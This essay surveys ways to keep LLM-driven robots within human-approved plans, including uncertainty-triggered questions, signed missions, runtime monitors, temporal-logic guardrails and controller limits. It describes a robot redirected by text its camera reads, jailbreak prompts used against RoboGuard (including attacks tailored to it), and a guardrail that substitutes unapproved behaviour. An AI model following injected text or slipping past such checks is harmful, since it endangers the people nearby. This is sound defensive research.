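If ε is 15% and there are 400 calibration cases, the basic method sets q̂ at the 341st lowest of the 400 scores. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below q̂ in at least 341 out of 401 cases, or about 85%. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks for help more often.

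That 85% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee holds for the set the designer actually collected. For tasks with several steps, they score each sequence by the correct step in which the model has the least confidence, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

KnowNo was tested on two real robots. One, a robot arm, sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but its instructions included only some of those preferences. The other worked in an office kitchen and received ambiguous requests, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there were two bowls and one was metal.

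| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | How often it asked | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, several steps | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
| Office kitchen, one step | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

The share of correct plans met its target in both tests. The share of completed tasks in the kitchen did not, because the guarantee covers only the choice of step, and the robot can still drop the bowl. A simpler rule, which added the most probable options until their combined probability reached a threshold, needed more help to reach the same share of correct plans. Under that rule, the robot asked for help at 72% of steps when sorting food and in 81% of kitchen trials.

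Even so, KnowNo, which asks for help only when it is uncertain, did so in 92% of the sorting trials. The researchers had made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so an ordinary household would probably get fewer questions. The rate also depends on the language model. In the kitchen cases, the same method would have asked 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and current models should do much better. A later method, *LBAP* (2024), adds a feasibility estimate for each step to bring the model's confidence closer to its actual chance of success.

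The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and this assumption is weakest during replanning. In the calibration sequences for tasks with several steps, each situation follows from correct earlier steps, which is not true for a robot that has just knocked the mug on its side. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot can carry out whatever step it selects, and that the text describes all the relevant objects correctly. To extend the guarantee to recoveries, a designer would have to include failed grasps, missing mugs and interrupted trips in the calibration set. Labelling 400 sequences took about four hours, so this is feasible for a manufacturer, but the failures in a particular home may still differ from those in the set.

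The guarantee also holds only on average, so a robot with a 15% failure rate could handle nearly every cup correctly but get most decisions involving a child wrong, if those decisions are rare. And the method assumes that the person always picks the correct option when it appears, an assumption that the studies of pilots and software users do little to support.

KnowNo also measures whether the model is unsure what to do, while an approver would want the robot to consider whether a step was approved. A robot can be quite sure about a step that the person never approved. If one clean mug is left in the cupboard, the model may give that mug a probability of 0.95, and the robot may take it without asking, even if it's an heirloom. Uncertainty is a good reason to ask, but it works best as an addition to a rule about which changes need approval.

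### What happens when people are asked too often

Studies of people supervising several unmanned vehicles give the best evidence on the burden of repeated requests. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) used the search-and-track system described above, whose planner could produce a new schedule within seconds. The researchers limited alerts about better schedules to one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. When a button lit up and a sound played, the operator could compare the new schedule with the current one and accept, reject or try to change it. Operators could also request a new schedule at any time.

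Rapid replanning raised the operators' workload and lowered overall system performance. The operators disagreed about when to accept the automated planner's prompts. At least a third ignored the set intervals, and about 35% said the planner frustrated them. Those who worked with the prompts did better and had a lower workload than those who ignored them.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, then let 29 operators choose the interval between prompts. Each operator ran three 15-minute missions that started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could set any interval from 1 to 360 seconds with a dial, or switch the prompts off.

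| Starting interval | Average interval over the mission | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65 seconds | Fewest targets found, least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 70 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 102 seconds | About as good as 45 seconds at finding and tracking targets |

Operators changed the interval in 62% of the missions. They usually moved away from the extremes but stayed fairly close to their starting interval, so the default had a lasting effect. Workload no longer differed between the three conditions, which suggests that choosing the interval helped people keep their workload manageable. But starting at 30 seconds still led to worse results.

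How often operators opened the new schedules did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so reading more schedules probably doesn't explain the poorer results at 30 seconds. The prompts may have distracted operators from the mission, although Clare and colleagues didn't test this directly. But many operators found 120 seconds too long to wait, perhaps because they were bored.

These numbers don't translate directly into a rule for a kitchen. A robot that needs 1.2 changes during a 12-step, five-minute task would ask about once every four minutes, much less often than the slowest setting. Approving each step separately would mean a prompt every 25 seconds, within the range where operators did badly. Someone supervising ten such robots in a care home would get prompts about as often, even if each robot asked only about changes.

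The vehicles also had a workable plan to follow while the operator ignored a prompt, because the last approved plan still worked, though it was no longer the best available. A household robot often has no such fallback. If the mug in its approved plan has disappeared, the robot can't continue with that plan.

### Weighing a question against an unapproved change

Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the chance that it prevents something bad. Let u be the chance that the person would refuse the change if they understood it, d the chance that they notice the problem when they read it, and H the cost of going ahead with an unwanted change. Let c be the cost of interrupting them and w the expected cost of having the robot wait. Asking is worthwhile if:

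u × d × H > c + w

Suppose people would refuse 5% of changes of a certain kind and, when asked, would notice the problem 60% of the time, and each question takes 30 seconds. If waiting is safe, asking makes sense only if an unwanted change would cause more than about 17 minutes of trouble. Taking the wrong clean mug causes a minute or two of trouble, so the robot should take it without asking, perhaps with a notification. Spilling tea on a laptop causes far more than 17 minutes of trouble, and scalding a child is a harm that shouldn't be measured in minutes.

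Questions about trivial changes make the important ones less useful if people stop reading carefully, because d falls and the threshold rises. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's software experiment, an unwanted change would have to waste about 74 minutes before a question was worth asking.

For the tea, this suggests a mixture of rules. The robot could retry a grasp twice without asking, provided the mug hasn't moved toward an edge. It could also adjust its route or the final position within limits the person approved at the start. It should ask before it touches an object that isn't in the plan, swaps the mug for one that might hold something different, or changes the goal. It should also ask if a person has come close to the route or the placemat since the approval. When it asks, it should show what has changed and why, because the person will have trouble finding the new line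 if they get the full plan again. No experiment has yet compared such a mixture with the simpler rules on a physical robot.

The remaining term, w, depends on when the problem occurs. Before the first approval, the robot is standing still with an empty gripper and can wait indefinitely. In the middle of the task, stopping can be dangerous. An arm that halts while holding a full mug above a child's hand has to move away before it asks anything. A robot that stops halfway through pouring will overfill the cup, and one that stops after lighting the stove leaves a flame burning. When a person told Huang and colleagues' robot to stop, the language model responded with "done", which ends the plan. If the robot were carrying tea to the table, that response alone would leave the tea in the gripper.

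A designer can reduce w by giving the robot an approved way to wait. For each stage of the task, the original plan could name a safe state, such as putting the mug on the nearest clear surface away from the edge, turning off the burner, or tilting the jug upright. The person approves these states at the start, so the robot can move to one without asking again. The robot should also ask its questions when it can safely wait. For example, it can check for a child near the table before it lifts the mug, and ask while the tea is still on the counter.

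The person may also never answer, perhaps because they have left the room. A robot that waits indefinitely may run down its battery while holding a hot drink. The approved plan could include a time limit, after which the robot leaves the mug in a safe place, sends a message with the mug's location, and ends the task without bringing the tea.

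## Ways to hold execution to the approved plan

A person who approves the four steps for fetching the tea may also approve some limits: the robot must take the blue mug, put it on the kitchen table, and stay at least a metre from the child. Adding these limits to the language model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey them, because models don't always follow their prompts. Enforcing the limits requires separate software that can block a command regardless of the model's output.

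### Keeping the approved plan unchanged

The simplest safeguard is to store exactly what the person approved and refuse to run anything else. The usual tool is a hash, a short code computed from a file. In practice, changing even one character of the file gives a different code.

1. Once all repairs are finished, software writes the plan in a fixed format, including every parameter, the chosen objects, and the versions of the skills and models that will carry it out.
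2. It computes the hash and stores it with the person's approval. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who approved the plan.
3. Before each step, the robot recomputes the hash of the plan it has loaded.
4. If the two hashes differ, the robot doesn't move.

The software versions matter because an overnight update to the "pick up the mug" skill could change the robot's grip while the plan's wording stays the same.

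Drones already use a looser form of this check. Under MAVLink's *Mission (Plan) Protocol*, a common standard for communicating with drones, a drone can broadcast one identifier for its flight plan, another for its geofence (the region it must stay inside), and a third for its safe points. The operator's ground station compares these with its own records to detect changes. This is mainly meant to avoid unnecessary data transfers, so a mismatch prompts the ground station to download the plan again but doesn't stop the drone. The identifiers can also be random numbers unrelated to the plan's contents.

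Requiring execution to match the approved plan exactly is too strict for a robot that replans, since even a harmless change would stop it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) has the user sign a set of limits instead. The signed "mission" names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits and an expiry time. A language model may draft the mission, but the user has to confirm it. During the task, a small program checks each action the model proposes and rejects any that fall outside the mission.

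Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice redirecting deliveries to Station 103. The model may plan a new route, but the robot can't follow it until the operator signs a new version of the mission. Even if the notice is genuine, the robot isn't allowed to change its destination based on text its camera sees.

In a preliminary test, two language models proposed actions outside the signed mission in 109 trials, and the program rejected all of them, as a fixed comparison should. Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that the comparison can still fail if its inputs are wrong. The user may sign the wrong destination or permit too many objects. The software that converts the model's output into a standard form may give two different commands the same label. The robot may also misidentify the room it is in. In the kitchen, the camera could misidentify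 a blue sugar bowl as the blue mug, and the program could then let the gripper close on it because the mission permits the mug.

An approval that is valid when someone checks an action may no longer be valid when the system carries it out, as *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out. A hash of the plan cannot detect this, because it stays the same when the kitchen changes. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a stricter approach for software agents, in which each approval works only once and lapses if the target, a value or the state of the system has changed. This would stop a robot that restarts after a power cut from fetching a second mug of tea, but it would also block a second attempt at a missed grasp unless the approval stated how many attempts were allowed.

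Even a perfect match shows only that the approved text reached the robot. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) presents a prototype that stops anyone from reusing one plan's authorization for another, but it does not ensure that the agent then runs the authorized plan. Code written by a language model can look correct to a reviewer and still misbehave in particular scenes, and a matching hash shows only that the robot is running the code that was approved. An unchanged plan guarantees even less for a VLA, because its motions may not follow its text.

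### Checking conditions while a step runs

Software can also monitor the robot as it acts. Some systems check only before and after each skill. *A Unified Framework for Real-Time Failure Handling in Robotics Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, describes checking a skill's preconditions before it starts and its expected results after it ends. If the mug slips on the way to the table, such a check detects the slip only when the robot arrives.

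Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, describe a system that checks during the step:

1. The language model writes the next step along with conditions that should hold while the robot carries it out. For "go to the table" after picking up a box, the condition is that the robot is holding the box.
2. Every 0.2 seconds, a vision-language model looks at a camera image and answers yes or no to whether each condition holds.
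3. If any answer is no, the robot abandons the skill, and the language model writes a new step.

The researchers compared DoReMi with SayCan, which gets no reports of failure, and with Inner Monologue, which gets reports only after each skill. The first three rows below come from simulations in which the researchers made the robot drop or misplace things. The last row comes from tests in which they knocked objects out of a real humanoid robot's hands.

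| Task | SayCan | Inner Monologue | DoReMi | DoReMi with extra detector training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks, with placement errors of up to 3 cm | 31% | 75% | 86% | Not tested |
| Carry a box, with a 4% chance of dropping it each second | 42% | 46% | 94% | 96% |
| Collect food, with the same drop rate and 10% of pick-ups failing | 18% | 21% | 37% | 91% |
| Collect food with a real humanoid | Not tested | 20% | 20% | 90% |

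Immediate detection helped a great deal when the robot was carrying a single box, but the results for collecting food show that the benefit depends heavily on the detector's accuracy. In that more cluttered scene, the original vision model was right 75% of the time. Guo and colleagues trained it further on 128 labelled images, which raised its accuracy to 95% and the simulated success rate from 37% to 91%. A household robot would face many more kinds of clutter, but current vision models are much better than the one they used.

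In *FRAMES*, Periasami, Luo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a humanoid with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Each skill comes with a "monitor contract" that states its preconditions and what counts as success or failure. About once a second, the monitor compares three camera views with the same views from before the skill began. It also receives measurements of movement and contact. It then labels the skill as in progress, successful or failed, and a failure stops the robot.

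The monitor was tested on 100 simulated runs, half of them failures such as dropping a box, lifting the wrong one or putting it in the wrong place. It detected 48 of the 50 failures and labelled the other two as still in progress, not as successes. It accepted 46 of the 50 successful runs. Three of its four false alarms came when the robot's hands were close to the box without touching it. The simulator supplied exact contact data, which a real robot would have to measure with sensors.

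False alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most steps succeed. If 10% of steps failed and the monitor had the same error rates, it would raise about 17 alarms per 100 steps, seven of them false. Checking more often can make this worse. A detector that checks five times a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks has a 78% chance of interrupting a successful 30-second trip, if its errors are independent. Requiring several detections in a row before stopping would reduce false alarms, but the robot would take longer to stop.

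Delay limits what these monitors can prevent. With one check a second, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 50 centimetres between checks, enough to carry the mug over and past a child's hand. Such a monitor is better suited to detecting that the robot has the wrong mug. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses faster geometric checks. When a robot moves a lobster in a pan, software measures the pan's angle and its distance from the lobster. If the angle grows, the robot needs to correct it before anything falls out. The same check would suit a full mug if the camera can see it.

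When the camera can't see the mug, the monitor should report the mug's state as unknown. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), which concerns groups of surveillance robots, argues that a monitor is worse than none if it treats missing evidence as a sign that all is well. A designer also has to decide how much doubt is enough to stop the robot. In *EMPIRIC* (2026), an expected result counts as unmet only if it is more likely false than true. That threshold is reasonable for deciding whether two blocks are stuck together, but when the robot is carrying hot tea near a child, even a 10% chance that the mug is tipping should be enough to stop it.

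None of these systems was designed around human approval. DoReMi's language model writes the conditions and replans without human approval when one fails. Like CAPE's preconditions, these conditions mostly cover what a step needs to succeed. A designer could display them beside the steps so that the person could add others, such as "the mug stays upright", before approving the plan. The robot could then enter its approved safe state if a condition were violated.

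### Rules about order and time

Some limits apply to the whole task. Linear temporal logic lets a designer state them precisely enough for software to check. It combines simple facts that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is holding the mug", with a few operators:

- G means "at every moment".
- F means "at some moment from now on".
- X means "at the next moment".
- A U B means "A holds until B becomes true, and B does become true".

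With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the rule "never carry the hot mug over a person" becomes:

G ¬(holding_mug ∧ mug_hot ∧ mug_above_person)

Under this constraint, the three facts must never all be true at once. The robot could follow the approved plan for the tea but take the shortest path, over the arm of a child at the counter.

| Moment | Holding the mug | Mug is hot | Mug above a person | Rule |
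|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes on the mug | Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| The arm pulls the mug back over the child's arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| The robot reaches the table | Yes | Yes | No | Already broken |
| The robot lets go of the mug | No | Yes | No | Already broken |

To check a rule, software converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. This rule needs only two states, "kept" and "broken", with no arrow leading back from "broken" to "kept". The software goes through the plan moment by moment, following an arrow at each one, and rejects the plan if it reaches "broken".

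The hard part is giving the software the facts it needs. The four-line plan doesn't mention the child, so the software needs a predicted path for the mug and the current position of the child's arm. If it checks only the start and end of each step, the plan passes, because the mug is above the arm only between those points. An ordinary camera can't tell whether tea is hot, so a cautious designer might treat every full mug as hot. Someone also has to define "above". If it means directly overhead, the robot is allowed to carry the mug five centimetres to one side of the child's hand.

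Few people could write such a formula, so a language model usually translates their request into one. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has a model paraphrase the request 20 times and write ten formulas for each paraphrase. Software then groups the formulas that mean the same thing and keeps the largest group. On the paper's drone tasks, this voting raised translation accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0%. Voting works well when the mistakes are scattered, but if the request is ambiguous and most of the paraphrases contain the same misreading, it selects the wrong formula.

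SELP then enforces the formula while the language model writes the plan. Suppose the drone has to visit B before A, but the model gives A a 75% probability of being the next stop and B 19%. The automaton shows that going to A first breaks the rule, so SELP sets A's probability to zero and the model chooses again from the remaining options. This prevents the model from writing any step that would make the rules impossible to satisfy.

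Wu and colleagues tested this on simulated drones visiting rooms and a simulated arm sorting blocks, with one to five rules per task. They also tested the Safety Chip, an earlier system from *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) that checks each step against similar formulas and prompts the model to try again after a violation.

| Planner | Drone: finished | Drone: finished within the rules | Arm: finished | Arm: finished within the rules |
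|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 79.6% | 10.6% | 45.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.8% |
| Safety Chip | 91.8% | 84.4% | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| SELP | 100% | 95.2% | 99.4% | 93.6% |

Code as Policies finished nearly four-fifths of the drone tasks but followed the rules in only about a tenth of them. Newer models would probably do better without help, but the gap shows that a completion rate is a poor measure of whether a robot followed its instructions. SELP's failures may come largely from mistranslating a person's rule into a formula, since a plan can satisfy the wrong formula and still break the rule.

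*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which enforces rules that the robot's designer sets in advance, whereas SELP enforces the user's own. The designer's rules also give third parties some protection from a user who means harm. In the tests, the rules were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. A language model that never sees the user's request applies the rules to the robot's current map and writes temporal-logic formulas specific to that place. Other software then checks the proposed plan against the formulas.

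The researchers used prompts designed to make the planner write harmful plans. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of these attempts that succeeded from 92.3% to 2.3%, while all the safe tasks still went ahead. On a real wheeled robot, all of the attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it. The success rate in simulation rose to 5.2% when the researchers tailored the prompts to RoboGuard with full access to its internal state. Most of RoboGuard's failures came from missing rules, for instance when it failed to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

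RoboGuard also updates its formulas as the robot explores. In one test, the map contained no people at first, so the robot was free to search. Once the robot found a person, the software added a rule against driving into them. A check made only at approval could not have included that rule. But when a plan breaks the formulas, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that satisfies them, and nobody has approved the replacement.

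### Limits in the motion controller

The controller, the software that drives the motors, can enforce limits without any information about the plan. Many times a second, it reads each command and the robot's speed, position and measured forces. If a command exceeds the speed limit, the controller reduces the speed. If the measured force gets too high, the controller stops the arm or makes it yield.

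To keep the gripper inside a region, the controller has to slow it before it reaches the boundary. If the gripper is a distance d from the edge and can brake at a rate a, it can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies:

v ≤ √(2ad)

Ten centimetres from the edge, an arm that can brake at two metres per second squared has a speed limit of about 0.63 metres per second. A real controller would use a lower limit to allow for delays and for the parts of the arm and mug that extend beyond the gripper.

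These limits apply whether a planner, a program or a VLA chose the motion, so they still hold when the robot's motion doesn't match its own text. But they depend on correct measurements, and a region fixed to the room doesn't move with the child. Force limits don't protect against hot tea, which can scald someone without the arm touching them. Hard braking can cause a spill, so a robot carrying a full mug needs a limit on acceleration as well as speed.

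### Expectations that nobody wrote down

All of these methods enforce only what someone has written down. Each could work perfectly and still allow something the approver would have refused.

| Method | What it takes in | What it checks | What it could still allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan integrity | The approved plan or limits, and what the robot is about to run | Whether they match | The robot carries out the approved plan after a child has sat down by the placemat |
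| Execution monitor | Conditions for each step, camera images and sensor data | Whether each condition holds | The robot holds the mug securely and puts it down on an open passport |
| Temporal-logic rules | Formulas and facts about each moment | Whether the sequence obeys the formulas | The robot carries the mug past the child's face, beside it and never above it |
| Controller limits | Maximum speed and force, and permitted regions | Each motor command | The robot slowly and gently puts the mug on the rim of the table |

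The mathematical guarantees also don't show that the specification itself is right. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies its formulas, but note that safety depends on whether those formulas match what the designer meant. Chepuri and Srivastava likewise prove that their program enforces the signed mission, but say this doesn't show the mission is sensible.

Writing more rules helps only up to a point, because approvers can't list every assumption behind their approval. Broad rules can also block the task. A robot that has to stay a metre away from everyone can't put tea within reach of the person who asked for it. RoboGuard uses a model to work out specific rules from general ones, which covers more cases than most people would list, but the model can miss some too.

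### The Perseverance drives

The two Mars drives that Claude planned in December 2025 used several of these methods together. According to NASA JPL, the model used high-resolution orbital images and terrain slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It then laid out a path with waypoints, which are fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic adds that Claude wrote the commands in the rover's programming language, joined ten-metre segments into a route, and revised its work before the engineers reviewed it.

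According to Anthropic, the engineers used a simulation to check that the commands suited the flight software, project the rover's positions and look for hazards along the route. In one of the minor fixes, the drivers divided the route more finely at a narrow corridor because images taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. A check that compared the plan only with the orbital data might have missed the problem.

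The drivers also planned the start of the second drive themselves, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. The map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* marks this stretch separately from Claude's route.

The engineers approved a series of waypoints and a region around the route, but not the exact path of the wheels. The rover's onboard navigation system, AutoNav, steers around obstacles between waypoints and may only choose paths inside that region, which the map marks as "keep-in zones". The map therefore shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

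Almost everything about this case favoured approval in advance. The engineers had hours to review a route over terrain that barely changes, and JPL's teams had 28 years of experience planning such drives. There were no people who could step into the rover's path, and it averaged less than three centimetres per second on the second drive. If something looked wrong, the rover could usually stop and wait for instructions without dropping anything or hurting anyone.

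Stopping doesn't solve every problem even on Mars, where an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. A robot carrying hot tea has far fewer safe places to stop, and the person approving its plan may have ten seconds and no training. Two features of the Mars drives would still work in a kitchen. The robot could have a keep-in zone that excludes the area around the child's chair, and the person could look around the room before approving the plan, in case the planner's cameras missed something.
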